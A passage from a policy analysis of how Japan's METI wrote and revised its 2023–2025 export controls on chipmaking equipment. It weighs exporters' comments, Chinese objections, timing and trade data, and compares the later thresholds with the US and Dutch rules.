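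METI kept the provision but narrowed it in the notice. It now covers a machine only if the cleaning chamber is separate from the chambers that do other work, so a machine that etches and removes oxide in the same chamber is not controlled under it. This resolves much of the complaint about etching machines. METI also excluded physical cleaning with an inert gas and machines designed to strip resist from a wafer.

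The inert gas exclusion fits CISTEC's point that almost all machines with several chambers have a cleaning gas or argon, which is an inert gas. CISTEC had not mentioned resist strippers. METI may have thought of excluding them itself, or another company or association may have asked for it. The same could be true of the changes that do match CISTEC's requests.

CISTEC had also suggested changing "chambers" to "process chambers", so that a chamber used only to move wafers would not count, and "surface" to "wafer surface", so that the entry would cover only machines that process wafers before they are cut up. METI adopted neither phrase. The requirement for a separate cleaning chamber may not help every maker of bonding machines, because a bonding machine can have a separate chamber for plasma cleaning. As written, the entry could still cover such a machine unless one of the exclusions applied.

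METI accepted that its own text for the two cleaning entries was too wide, or at least unclear, but it wrote a different limit rather than adopt CISTEC's text for either one. This suggests that CISTEC's role was more to point out problems than to draft the rules.

### Mask inspection and pellicles

The inspection entry covers machines designed to inspect EUV masks or the blanks they are made from. CISTEC understood METI to mean machines that look for particles and defects, but thought exporters could misread the entry as covering machines that measure a mask's dimensions, the position of its pattern or how much light it reflects. In the notice, METI limited the entry to machines that check for defects, including particles.

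CISTEC had asked for this change, but it does little for Lasertec, whose machines for EUV masks and blanks do the kind of inspection that stayed under control. Companies that sell measuring machines gain from it. A match between an entry and a company's field can therefore be misleading, because a change to the entry may not affect the controls on that company's main product.

CISTEC made other requests about this entry that could have mattered more to a company like Lasertec. It asked for an accuracy threshold, on the grounds that Japan hoped to get the control adopted internationally. It also asked how exporters should tell controlled machines from existing photomask inspection machines, and wanted METI to replace "designed" with "specially designed". METI used "specially designed" for pellicles in the same ordinance, but not for these machines. A machine built mainly for older masks but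 also designed to inspect EUV masks could therefore be harder to exclude from the control.

CISTEC asked METI to define "pellicle" in the notice, and METI did. The notice defines it as a film joined to a frame and designed to protect a mask or reticle from particle contamination. CISTEC also asked whether a film, frame or adhesive sold separately would count. The definition seems to help with that question, because a film without a frame is not a pellicle under this wording.

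But CISTEC had also questioned whether controlling EUV pellicles served any purpose. It argued that pellicles are useless without an EUV lithography machine and that a factory can make masks without them. This objection and the proposal to delete the dry cleaning provision were the closest CISTEC came to asking METI to drop an item. In both cases, METI clarified the wording and kept the control.

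### Requests that did not reach the text

The best-known control entry affecting Tokyo Electron covers machines designed to coat, bake or develop resist formulated for EUV lithography. CISTEC said it understood this to mean machines used only for EUV resist, and asked whether machines also used for older argon fluoride lithography would be exempt. The final notice contains no definition that settles the question. The ordinance doesn't require a machine to work only with EUV resist, so a machine designed to handle both kinds probably needs a licence.

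METI had good reason not to accept CISTEC's reading. If it had exempted every machine that could also handle an older resist, a maker could have escaped the control by giving all its EUV machines that ability. CISTEC asked much the same question about machines that coat EUV masks and machines that make EUV pellicles, where the same problem would have arisen. METI added no definition for those either.

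CISTEC's request on selective metal deposition might have weakened the control in a similar way. The entry covers machines that grow tungsten or molybdenum only in chosen places, without a barrier film, in a vacuum or an inert gas. CISTEC thought METI had physical vapour deposition in mind, in which a machine knocks atoms off a solid block and onto the wafer. It doubted that the argon or nitrogen plasma in such a machine counted as an inert gas environment, and asked METI to name the method instead. But selective growth of tungsten normally relies on a chemical reaction at the surface, so CISTEC's wording could have excluded the machines the entry was meant to cover. METI kept its original wording.

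The request about carbon hard masks is harder to explain this way. A carbon hard mask is a tough film that protects parts of the wafer during etching. The entry covers machines designed to deposit carbon hard masks more than 100 nanometres thick with a stress below 450 megapascals. Stress can be compressive, when the film pushes outwards against the wafer, or tensile, when it pulls inwards. Engineers often write compressive stress as a negative number, so a film with a compressive stress of 800 megapascals would be at minus 800, which is below 450 even though the magnitude is well above it. CISTEC asked METI to write "compressive stress" if that was what it meant. METI left the word as it was and didn't explain it in the notice.

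CISTEC also asked METI to add limits to the main deposition entry, but METI did not. One part of the entry covers any machine designed to deposit cobalt by electroplating, and CISTEC wanted METI to specify things such as the chip generation, the film thickness or the amount of cobalt. CISTEC considered "barrier film or liner" too broad a description of the films made by certain atomic layer deposition machines, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time. It suggested a limit based on the film's content of a metal with a high melting point, but left the percentage blank. METI kept the broad wording and stated in its notice that the entry includes machines that deposit a barrier selectively so that the metal filling a hole can touch the conductor beneath it.

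METI also left "bottom-up deposition" and "metal contact layer" undefined, although CISTEC had asked for definitions of both. CISTEC noted that the draft notice dealt with the ratio of the speeds at which a machine removes silicon-germanium and silicon, but did not define "etching selectivity". The final notice does not define it either. It requires exporters to measure the ratio on material with at least 30% germanium, but only for dry etching, even though the wet etching entry uses the same ratio.

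### Why METI moved on some entries and not others

METI may have held firm on the main deposition entry to stay aligned with the United States. CISTEC estimated that this entry covered nearly all of the American deposition category, so adding a threshold for cobalt could have made the two countries' rules differ. METI may have had more freedom to change the cleaning, inspection and pellicle entries, which had no counterpart in that American category. But the carbon hard mask and selective metal entries had no counterpart in it either, and METI didn't change those.

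METI's own aims explain the results somewhat better. The changes it made mostly removed machines it had no obvious reason to control, such as ordinary wet cleaners and machines that measure masks. The changes it refused would often have exempted machines it wanted to control. On this view, METI decided what to control, and exporters helped it avoid controlling other machines by accident. They had real influence, but only where METI agreed that a machine was harmless.

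Putting the changes in the notice was also convenient, because METI could define a term there without rewriting a measure it had already discussed with allied governments. There was little time for larger changes. The notice's document number begins with 20230509, which suggests that officials registered it on 9 May, ten days after the comment period closed.

The origin of at least one limit in METI's notice is hard to trace. One deposition entry covers machines that form certain insulating films containing silicon and carbon. In the notice, METI limited it to machines designed to cover the side walls of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. CISTEC's paper does not comment on this entry. The limit may have been in the draft, or METI may have added it at someone else's request.

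### What CISTEC thought of the overall design

CISTEC broadly supported the rule, calling it epoch-making in its general paper. It praised METI for confining the list control to something like chokepoints and welcomed the bulk licences that would keep supplies moving to places such as South Korea and Taiwan.

CISTEC did not object to controlling advanced equipment, so its comments can't show what METI would have done if CISTEC, as the main exporters' body, had opposed the whole measure. The comments also make it harder to argue that METI forced the rule on an unwilling industry, though SEAJ's members may have been less pleased.

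CISTEC was also somewhat puzzled that METI had presented the rule as Japan's own measure, since the advisers had urged caution about acting alone. It suspected that METI had played down cooperation with allies because it was so keen to deny following Washington. It suggested that METI announce that the United States, the Netherlands and perhaps the European Union were expected to adopt similar controls. Again arguing for a level playing field, CISTEC wanted other countries in the chip supply chain to adopt the list too, and mentioned press reports from Hong Kong and South Korea of a surge in enquiries about used Japanese machines.

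CISTEC also asked METI to explain the worsening security environment in more concrete terms. METI had denied aiming at any particular country, but CISTEC thought the measure was obviously meant to deter countries that might use advanced weapons to challenge the international order. METI is therefore unlikely to have chosen neutral language to please CISTEC. Fear of Chinese retaliation is a better explanation, although METI also had a legal reason to stay neutral, because the list applied to every destination.

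CISTEC's question about mature technology was harder for METI to answer. CISTEC said that the chips METI called advanced used technology that was five or six years old, and that the machines for making them were already sold around the world without a licence. It believed that Japan was controlling such established technology for the first time. It asked what technical development had made the machines a military concern, and what had changed in the security environment to justify controlling them now. It had also heard that some of the 23 items could make older, low-end chips, and asked METI to take that into account when it considered licences.

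METI's outline of the final rule didn't mention the comments. It gave the same reasons for the controls as the minister had in March, in almost the same words: preventing military use, supplementing the Wassenaar Arrangement and taking account of other countries' latest controls.

The structure of the list revived an older dispute. METI had once worked with three industry bodies on a plan to reorganise Japan's control list by type of product, but turned it down because the list followed the international regimes, with a section for each. Now METI had put machines that Wassenaar did not cover into the section for Wassenaar items. CISTEC argued that this in effect abandoned the reason for refusing the plan, and asked to resume the talks. METI kept the new machines in that section in May and did not reorganise the list.

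CISTEC also repeated its January request for a list of worrying foreign buyers. It saw this as a supplement to the equipment list, and a better tool for new technologies that are hard to define by detailed specifications. The May rules contain no such list. METI does not appear to have met any of the general requests that it could have met in the text of the rule, but it met several of the technical ones at least in part. Exporters seem to have had more success when they could show that a particular phrase would cover machines it wasn't meant to.

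### The Chinese objections

Three Chinese business groups publicly attacked the draft on the same day that CISTEC filed its comments. Huanqiu (2023), in *中国贸促会、中国机电商会、中国半导体行业协会发表声明*, carried statements from the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), a chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics, and the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It is not clear whether the groups also sent their statements to METI.

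CCPIT said the list went far beyond normal export controls and beyond what other countries had proposed. It complained that the list contained many widely used civilian goods, including some that Wassenaar expressly leaves uncontrolled. It also argued that chipmaking machines could not themselves serve a military purpose and that most of the chips they made went into consumer electronics. SEAJ had made a similar argument about consumer goods to Washington in 2020.

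The claim that Japan's controls were broader than the American ones is partly right, since most of METI's deposition entries went beyond the American list. But comparing only the lists makes the American controls look narrower than they were, because it leaves out the US end-use control on advanced chip production in China.

CCPIT objected on legal grounds that METI denied China the easier licensing it offered to 42 other places. CCPIT said this might break World Trade Organization rules that require members to treat one another equally and restrict their use of limits on the quantity of trade. METI had replied to such criticism that the control applied everywhere. CSIS noted that much of the press coverage still speculated that China was the target.

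METI made no visible concession on any of these points. It kept all 23 items and the difference in licensing between destinations. On the day METI issued the final rule, China said it firmly opposed the controls, and Chinese officials and experts predicted that they would backfire on Japan's chip sector, according to *Japan's chip-equipment export curbs slammed* (Ma, 2023). If fear of retaliation shaped the list, it probably did so before the draft appeared.

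The Chinese and Japanese critics agreed on one point, that the technical terms were vague. CCPIT also complained that METI had drafted the rule hastily and ignored the views of the companies concerned. When METI defined surface modification as silylation, it made the rule clearer for both a Chinese factory buying an ordinary wet cleaning machine and the Japanese company selling it. CISTEC is the more likely source of that change, because it had named the term and suggested a definition, while CCPIT had complained about vagueness only in general terms.

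## Did the industry delay the rules?

Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the United States issued its own on 7 October 2022. In the meantime, Japanese companies could still sell China many advanced machines that their American rivals could not. They benefited from the gap, but there is little evidence that they caused it. METI took the first 175 days to consult companies and allied governments and prepare the draft of 31 March 2023. The formal procedure took the remaining 114 days and ran on schedule.

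### The formal procedure

METI announced its timetable with the draft. Arab News' *Japan to introduce export curbs on chipmaking equipment* (2023), a Jiji news agency report, said that METI would accept comments until 29 April and hoped to start the controls in July. METI planned to promulgate the ordinance in May. It did so on 23 May and set the start for 23 July, as Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported the same day.

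The comment period lasted 30 days, counting the first and last days, which is the normal legal minimum. METI promulgated the rule 24 days after comments closed, and neither CISTEC's filing nor a Chinese trade group's changed the date. CISTEC had raised points about 13 of the 23 entries. The Chinese machinery and electronics chamber (CCCME) consulted its members and sent METI a written comment firmly opposing the draft, according to its *Solemn Statement from China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export*.

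The two months between promulgation and entry into force look more like a concession, though METI allowed about the same time in its next two rounds. CISTEC had complained in January that American rules often took effect on or soon after publication, and the wait spared exporters that problem.

| Round | Draft | Comments closed | Promulgated | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 March | 29 April | 23 May | 23 July | 61 days |
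| 2024 | Late April | 25 May | 8 July | 8 September | 62 days |
| 2025 | – | – | 28 March (cabinet orders); 3 April (ordinance and notice) | 28 May | 61 days from the cabinet orders, 55 from the ordinance |

The 2024 comment deadline comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Plans Mandatory Prior Notification for Companies Transferring Advanced Technology Overseas*, and the later dates come from METI's slides on the 2024 and 2025 revisions. The 2025 slides begin with promulgation, so only the wait after promulgation can be compared for that round.

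In 2023 and 2024, the rules took effect exactly two calendar months after promulgation. In 2025 that was true only of the cabinet orders, because METI promulgated the ordinance and notice six days later. The wait looks like an administrative routine rather than a favour that METI granted in 2023 and then kept out of habit, because the later rounds eased some controls while tightening others, and exporters had to wait about two months for the easing too. In 2024, for example, METI lifted controls on immersion lithography machines with poorer overlay accuracy, but only from 8 September.

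METI also moved faster in 2023 than in 2024. After comments closed, it took 44 days to promulgate the 2024 revision, nearly twice as long as the year before.

### The Dutch timetable

The Netherlands took longer than Japan. It announced its controls in early March 2023, about three weeks before METI published its draft, and they took effect on 1 September, 40 days after Japan's. The Dutch government published its regulation on 30 June, so Dutch exporters also had about two months' notice of the final text.

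Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi point out in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* that the Dutch lithography company ASML could keep shipping deep ultraviolet machines, the class below EUV, to China until the end of 2023. That gave ASML almost ten months after the Dutch announcement, while Japan's makers had less than four months between the draft and the start of the controls.

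ASML had a longer delay than Tokyo Electron or Nikon, but that doesn't necessarily show it had more influence, because the two deadlines meant different things. A Japanese maker that missed the July date could still apply for a licence. According to CISTEC's summary, Nishimura said that Japan's rule was not an embargo and that METI might approve exports where it saw no risk of military use.

### Where the first six months went

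The period before the draft is harder to judge. On 27 January 2023, 112 days after the American rules, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that they did not plan to announce the deal publicly and that carrying it out could take months while Japan and the Netherlands settled the legal arrangements. METI published its draft 63 days after the agreement.

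The need to agree on a list probably explains much of this time. The New York Times reported that the governments had held extensive technical discussions about which technologies to restrict. On 8 February, after the January deal, Amari said the parties had still not settled which machines it would cover. METI could hardly publish specifications until they had.

Japanese law added to the work of writing the rules. The United States could control a sale by describing the Chinese factory that would use the machine, whereas METI's approach required it to describe each machine. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that the Dutch could tighten some controls without publishing anything, for instance by moving from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. That works only for machines that already need a licence, and METI wanted to control machines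 that did not yet need one. Still, METI could amend the ordinance without going to the Diet or the cabinet, so the law explains a delay of some weeks better than it explains one of half a year.

Japan may have delayed its rules slightly to avoid appearing to follow Washington. Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023) reported on 13 March, after the Dutch announcement, that Japan's trade minister said the government had yet to decide on restrictions. METI published 23 detailed entries 18 days later, so the work must already have been well advanced. Letting the Dutch go first would have made Japan look less like a follower, but it can explain a delay of only about three weeks. The Dutch had the same concern. Reuters' *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports* noted that their prime minister, Mark Rutte, had said the Netherlands would not simply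 adopt American rules.

Diplomacy with China is also a plausible cause of the delay, but less evidence connects it with the dates. Kazuma Kishikawa, an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, wrote in a June 2023 analysis that attention would turn to whether and how China would retaliate. A government worried about retaliation had good reason to narrow the rule or avoid naming China, but publishing the same rule a few weeks later would have done much less to protect Japan.

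The companies could have lengthened the talks without asking for a delay. METI was holding hearings with them by 1 November, and collecting and debating technical facts takes time. Jiji reported, in a story carried by Arab News, that the rule would affect about ten Japanese firms, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and that METI had limited it to sophisticated machines in consideration of their business. This is unusually direct evidence that the companies' interests mattered before the draft appeared, but it concerns the rule's scope rather than its timing, and Jiji did not say who had asked for what. The requests that CISTEC published were about scope, wording, licensing and advance notice, and none was for a later start to this rule.

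### Did companies bring shipments forward?

Even if the companies did not cause the delay, they could profit from it by shipping machines to China before they needed a licence. There were signs of this as early as February 2023, when Tokyo Electron raised its profit forecast. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the increase came after Chinese chipmakers moved up deliveries, fearing that they would lose access to equipment. However, Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Hikes Outlook Despite China Chip Sanctions* (2023), which covered the same announcement, attributed the higher forecast to continued spending by chipmakers around the world and did not mention earlier deliveries.

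Chinese customs figures show no steady rush to buy Japanese equipment in the months after the draft. According to a table published by DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, China imported $601 million of chipmaking equipment from Japan in April, $323 million in May and $550 million in June. The total, $1.47 billion, was slightly below the first quarter's. But it was about 17% higher than a year earlier, while the first-quarter total had been about 10% lower than a year earlier.

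July's exports look more like a rush to ship early. In *2023年7月貿易統計* (2023), Kishikawa calculated that the volume of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports to China jumped 75.4% from June to July. He thought companies might have hurried to ship before 23 July, but also that Chinese factories might have been switching to equipment for less advanced chips. In *August 2023 Trade Statistics* (2023), he reported a major decline in Japan's equipment exports and linked it to the new controls. Companies bringing shipments forward would produce this pattern, but two months of trade data are weak evidence because a few large deliveries can move the figures.

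The best-known figure for the rush covers China's equipment imports from all countries, not just Japan. These imports reached nearly $5 billion in June and July, up 70% on the year before, according to China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. DigiTimes put the rise in imports from Japan at only 17% in June, so Japan's part in the surge must have come mainly in July.

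Tokyo Electron explained its Chinese sales differently. They rose 51% from a year earlier to 153.9 billion yen in the quarter to June, while its sales in every other region fell, and China's share of its sales reached 39.3%. On its August earnings call, the company attributed this to investment in mature chips and said it was winning new customers. "This is not just a passing trend for this year," Kawai said, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmakers Buy Up Legacy Technology, Tokyo Electron Says* (2023). A company would prefer its investors to believe this than to think that customers had simply moved up purchases from the next quarter. But Tokyo Electron had sold even more to China, 181.2 billion yen, in the quarter before the American rules, so a rush isn't needed to explain the June figure.

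Hayakawa and colleagues tested the question more carefully. They took Japan's monthly exports from January 2021 to December 2023 and compared those to China, including Hong Kong, with those to the 42 destinations that METI had opened to easier bulk licensing. They also compared chipmaking equipment with 27 kinds of similar machinery outside the new controls. In simplified form, their model is

exports = exp(a × announced + b × in force + other factors).

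Here "announced" equals 1 for chipmaking equipment sent to China from April to July 2023, and "in force" equals 1 for the same trade from August. Both are otherwise zero. Exports were eᵃ times what the comparison would predict after the announcement, and eᵇ times once the controls applied. The estimates of a run from 0.19 to 0.24, which puts exports 21% to 27% above the prediction. The estimates of b run from 0.53 to 0.58, which puts them 70% to 78% above it.

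Exports rose further after July. They should have fallen if companies had mainly been bringing sales forward, so the rise supports Tokyo Electron's account of lasting demand for mature equipment. Part of the rise is only relative, because Japan's equipment exports to the 42 destinations, especially Taiwan, were falling. Japan's trade statistics also put all chipmaking equipment under a single code, so growing sales of unlisted machines could hide a rush to ship listed ones and a subsequent collapse.

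Chinese import statistics are more detailed, with ten codes for this equipment. One of them, which covers projection lithography machines other than the older step-and-repeat type, shows the pattern of a rush. Between the announcement and the start of the controls, China's imports of these machines from Japan were 2.2 to 2.4 times the predicted level, and afterwards they did not differ significantly from it. Dry etching machines show a weaker version of the same pattern. Hayakawa and colleagues do not describe either as a rush, and the lithography code also covers machines that METI left uncontrolled. But it is the most likely code for Nikon's immersion machines, so Nikon may have gained more from the wait than most companies.

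ASML gained far more. After the Dutch controls began, China's imports from the Netherlands under the same code were six to ten times the predicted level. Economist Sander Tordoir, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

Five of Japan's 23 entries concern EUV production, and delaying controls on these did little for sales to China. China has been unable to import EUV lithography machines from the Netherlands since 2019, so its factories had little use for the equipment that goes with them. That gave Lasertec hardly any reason to seek a delay for its EUV mask inspection machines, or Tokyo Electron for its EUV coating machines. Tokyo Electron had more reason to want a delay for its etching, deposition and cleaning machines, which Chinese factories could use without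 EUV.

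## What did the 2024 and 2025 revisions loosen and tighten?

METI revised its equipment list twice after 2023. On 8 July 2024 it amended seven of the lettered entries, narrowing some and widening others. In April 2025 it added ten new entries and described only one change to an existing equipment entry as a loosening. The 2024 revision is the better test of industry's influence because it included an overlay threshold for lithography machines, which CISTEC had asked for in 2023.

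### The July 2024 amendment

METI cited a level playing field as its reason for the changes. In its slides on the amendment, it explained that it had considered other countries' latest controls on the 23 types of equipment and adjusted its own thresholds. Exporters usually use "level playing field" to mean that they should not face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, but METI used it to justify both loosening and tightening its controls.

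| Entry | Rule from July 2023 | Rule from September 2024 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography (ヲ) | Resolution value of 45 or less | Overlay must also be 2.4 nm or less | Narrower |
| Copper pre-cleaning (ヤ) and dry cleaning (マ) | Any machine that fits the description | Cleaning and removal machines only, not deposition machines | Narrower |
| Carbon hard masks (ヰ) | Any deposition with plasma | Chemical vapour deposition with plasma | Slightly narrower |
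| Cobalt plating (レ) | Electroplating | Electroplating or electroless plating, on wafers only | Mostly wider |
| Metals that set a transistor's switching voltage (レ) | Precursor vessel that works above 45°C | Precursor vessel that works above 30°C | Wider |
| Insulator between metal lines (オ) | Gap more than 50 nm deep | Gap at least as deep as it is wide | Wider |
| Filling with cobalt or tungsten by chemical vapour deposition (レ) | Voids and seams of 3 nm or less | No limit on voids, but tungsten deposition must be selective | Mostly wider |
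| Filling by atomic layer deposition (レ) | Tungsten or cobalt, in gaps over five times as deep as wide | Tungsten only, with no such ratio | Mixed |
| Films containing silicon and carbon (ラ) | Any machine working at 400–650°C, or one using radicals made away from the wafer | The same radical machines, and certain vertical furnaces | Unclear |

METI called its change to the insulator entry a clarification, but the change tightened the controls by covering more machines. The entry applies to gaps less than 25 nanometres wide. The old test required a depth of more than 50 nanometres, while the new one compares depth with width. A gap 20 nanometres wide and 30 deep was too shallow for the old test but meets the new one, because its depth is 1.5 times its width. Any gap that met the old test also meets the new one, because it is more than twice as deep as it is wide.

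In 2023, CISTEC asked METI to narrow the entry on cobalt plating equipment. METI instead added electroless plating, which deposits metal through a chemical reaction without an electric current. But it also limited the entry to machines that process wafers, which spares plating equipment for other industries. The US equipment list of October 2023 already covered both electroplating and electroless plating, with the same limit to wafers.

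The vertical furnace change is harder to classify as loosening or tightening. These furnaces heat many wafers at once, stacked in a holder. Tokyo Electron makes them, as does Kokusai Electric, a Japanese company that specialises in depositing films on batches of wafers. METI described the change as adding vertical furnaces, but the old entry already covered any machine that deposited the specified film at 400 to 650°C, so it should have included many of them.

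The new wording covers a furnace only if it has at least two vertical injectors. The silicon source and propene, a carbon-containing gas, must also enter through a different injector from the nitrogen or oxygen source. Read on its own, this wording is narrower than the old entry because it excludes furnaces that send all their gases through one injector and machines that treat one wafer at a time with heat alone. METI may have called the change an addition because it hadn't thought the old entry applied to furnaces. In that case, makers that had shared METI's reading now needed licences for the first time.

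The detail about injectors suggests that METI had advice from someone who knew how these furnaces work. That could have been a Japanese maker, but it could also have been an allied government or a foreign competitor.

METI added some related items to the control list in the same amendment. It controlled a type of scanning electron microscope for imaging chips, including models designed to reconstruct a chip's layout, but excluded microscopes that load wafers from the standard carriers used in chip factories. It also controlled recipes for making gate-all-around transistors, the design in the newest chips, but excluded technology for qualifying or maintaining tools such as chipmaking machines. Both exclusions suit equipment makers, though there is no evidence of who asked for them.

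### Where the overlay limit came from

The 2023 lithography test was based only on resolution. A typical immersion machine scores about 36, under the limit of 45, so it needed a licence regardless of how accurately it aligned one pattern with another. Since 8 September 2024, it has needed one only if its maximum overlay error, the misalignment between patterns, is also 2.4 nanometres or less. A machine with the same lens and an overlay error of 2.5 nanometres is no longer on the list, although the catch-all control can still apply.

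METI could make this change and still achieve most of its own aim. A factory without EUV machines can make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but only if the exposures line up very closely. A machine with poor overlay (the accuracy of that alignment) is less useful for this work, even if its lens is just as good as another machine's.

CISTEC had asked for the limit on 28 April 2023, arguing that METI should restrict the entry by "dedicated chuck overlay" with a view to future agreement in the international control regimes, but it did not propose a figure. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department published an equipment list that covered immersion machines with a resolution value of 45 or less and an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less. METI adopted the same overlay figure almost nine months later.

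Alignment with the United States explains this better than CISTEC's request does, because it accounts for both the date and the number, which CISTEC had not supplied. METI's definition is also close to the American one, since both are based on how accurately a machine places a pattern over one it printed earlier.

In the same paper, CISTEC used the same argument to request an accuracy threshold for machines that inspect EUV masks, but METI did not add one in 2024 or 2025. Only the overlay limit had an existing American figure for METI to adopt.

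The request may still have had some influence. CISTEC named the measure more than five months before the American list appeared, and METI could have raised the idea in its talks with Washington. But ASML uses the term "dedicated chuck overlay" for its own machines, and the Dutch were already preparing controls on them, so CISTEC may have picked up the idea from abroad.

There was a good case for putting Nikon and ASML under the same export rules, whoever made it. The Dutch list of 2023 covered immersion machines only if their overlay was 1.5 nanometres or less. Until September 2024, a machine with an overlay of 2 nanometres needed a Japanese licence if Nikon exported it from Japan, but not a Dutch licence if ASML exported it from the Netherlands. American rules could still restrict some of ASML's sales. The Dutch government extended its control to less precise immersion machines on 7 September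 2024, one day before a rule narrowing Japan's control took effect. The timing suggests that the two countries coordinated the changes.

In April 2023 CISTEC also asked METI to describe the controlled dry cleaning equipment as "cleaning or surface contaminant removal" machines, to make clear that cleaning was their main function. In 2024 METI inserted a term meaning "cleaning and removal machine" and gave almost the same reason. METI's change matches CISTEC's request more closely here than it did for the overlay limit, because CISTEC had proposed wording as well as an idea.

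But the American list of October 2023 also grouped these machines under removal and cleaning equipment, and exempted deposition equipment. METI added that exemption to both entries, although CISTEC had not asked for it. METI probably took the whole change from the American list, though CISTEC's earlier complaint gave the ministry a reason to welcome the clearer wording. The exemption is valuable to companies such as Tokyo Electron because a deposition machine may have a separate chamber that removes oxide before the machine deposits a film.

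The United States had also learned from Japan, adding to its October 2023 list many of the machine types that METI had listed in May. The two governments were therefore taking turns revising overlapping lists. An idea from a Japanese company could have reached Washington through METI and become an American threshold, but no published document shows that this happened.

### What METI added in 2025

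METI tightened far more than it loosened in the 2025 amendment. Its 2025 slides label 14 of 16 changes to controls on chipmaking and testing equipment as tightening, one as clarification and one as loosening. METI cited international cooperation and Japan's responsibility as a country that holds the technology as reasons. It did not repeat the level playing field argument in its summary.

| New entry | Main test |
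|---|---|
| Plasma doping (コ) | Ion implanters with radio-frequency and pulsed direct-current power |
| Lithography upgrades (エ) | Equipment that improves an immersion machine's resolution and overlay, or its output |
| Nanoimprint lithography (テ) | Overlay of 4.0 nm or less |
| Etching (ア) | Three kinds, including machines for making vertical connections through silicon |
| EUV pattern shaping (サ) | Machines that trim or reshape patterns printed with EUV |
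| Deposition (キ) | Five kinds, including machines for dense carbon films |
| Annealing (ユ) | Heating a 300 mm wafer above 1,000°C for under 2 milliseconds |
| Cleaning (メ) | Single-wafer machines that dry with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation |
| Wafer inspection (ミ) | Detecting defects of 21 nm or less on patterned wafers |
| Measurement (シ) | Two kinds, including overlay measurement accurate to 0.5 nm or better |

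The upgrade entry closes a gap that the 2024 overlay limit had left. The list required no licence for an immersion machine with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, so a Chinese factory could have bought one and then improved it. The new entry covers equipment that brings such a machine within both limits, as well as equipment that raises a controlled machine's average output by 1% or more.

Under METI's 2025 ordinance, which is the binding text, equipment needs a licence if it meets either of the two tests. METI's slides present both tests as required, so a company that relied on the slides could ship an upgrade without a licence it needed.

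The new cleaning entry closes another gap. Since 2023 the wet cleaning entry had covered only machines that use silylation to protect delicate structures during drying. Supercritical carbon dioxide also protects them, because it has no boundary between liquid and gas and therefore no surface tension. Sublimation avoids surface tension by turning a solid straight into gas. METI kept its 2023 definition and added single-wafer machines that use either of these methods. This reduces what Screen and Tokyo Electron could gain from the narrow definition.

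METI also broadened the controls on one kind of dry etching machine. The old entry required a gas valve that switched in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. The new entry raises the switching limit to 500 milliseconds and lowers the minimum to 10 zones. A machine with a 400-millisecond valve and 12 zones was not covered by the old entry but needs a licence under the new one if it meets the entry's other condition.

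METI labelled only one change a loosening. It raised the minimum thickness for carbon hard masks from 100 nanometres to 2 micrometres and replaced the stress limit with a density threshold of more than 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre, which removed the ambiguity about stress that CISTEC had raised in 2023. But METI also created an entry for machines that deposit carbon by chemical vapour deposition at a density above 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre, with no minimum thickness. As a result, only machines for less dense carbon films fall outside both entries. A machine that makes a mask 500 nanometres thick with a density of 1.65 grams per cubic centimetre, for example, is outside the loosened entry but inside the new one.

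The entry on selective tungsten and molybdenum deposition changed in a similar way. In 2025 METI removed the condition about a vacuum or inert gas, which CISTEC had questioned in 2023, but did not adopt CISTEC's suggested replacement wording. METI labelled the change a tightening, but it also limited the entry to machines that work in several steps across more than one chamber or station. A machine with a single chamber and station now seems to fall outside the entry, while the environment between steps no longer exempts a larger one.

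METI left the control on EUV mask inspection, Lasertec's main entry, unchanged in both revisions. The new inspection entry covers patterned wafers, not masks. The 2025 revision was more relevant to Nikon, Screen and Tokyo Electron, because METI added controls in the fields where they sell machines.

### How far CISTEC's comments changed the 2025 text

The draft came out in January 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes it as more specific and technically detailed than the earlier controls, with tighter limits on testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips.

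The United States had published another round of controls in December 2024. CISTEC, the exporters' body, matched several of METI's proposals to that round in its comments of 1 March 2025, including those on three kinds of chip design software and a type of overlay measuring machine. The short interval between the American controls and METI's proposals suggests that the two governments had discussed the items before either published them. Alignment with the United States is again the most likely source of these thresholds. Japan may also have had a commercial reason to keep its list close to the American one, since Washington had exempted Japan from the extended foreign direct product rule in December.

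CISTEC did not propose a different threshold for any of the ten new machine entries. Most of its comments on chipmaking concerned drafting errors and licensing. In 2023 it had commented on 13 of the 23 entries. The companies may have settled their concerns with METI in private this time, or they may have seen little point in contesting figures that the United States had already adopted.

| What CISTEC asked for in March 2025 | What METI issued in April 2025 |
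|---|---|
| Complete wording in the heading of the equipment list | The wording CISTEC asked for |
| No cross-reference to EUV masks in the entry on phase-shift masks | Cross-reference removed |
| "Accessories" instead of "accessory devices" in two mask entries | "Accessories" |
| A different division between masks and pellicles | Draft division kept |
| A note on masks fitted with pellicles that applies to every mask entry | Note kept for EUV masks only |
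| A frequency range for "high frequency" in etching and plasma doping | No definition added |
| No control on technology for using computers with advanced chips | Control kept |

CISTEC quoted the draft of the mask entries, so readers can see what METI changed. METI removed a mistaken cross-reference after CISTEC pointed out that an EUV mask reflects light while the phase-shift masks in question let light through, so no mask could belong to both groups. METI also replaced the term "accessory devices", which did not match the heading above it, but rejected CISTEC's proposed changes to how the entries treated pellicles.

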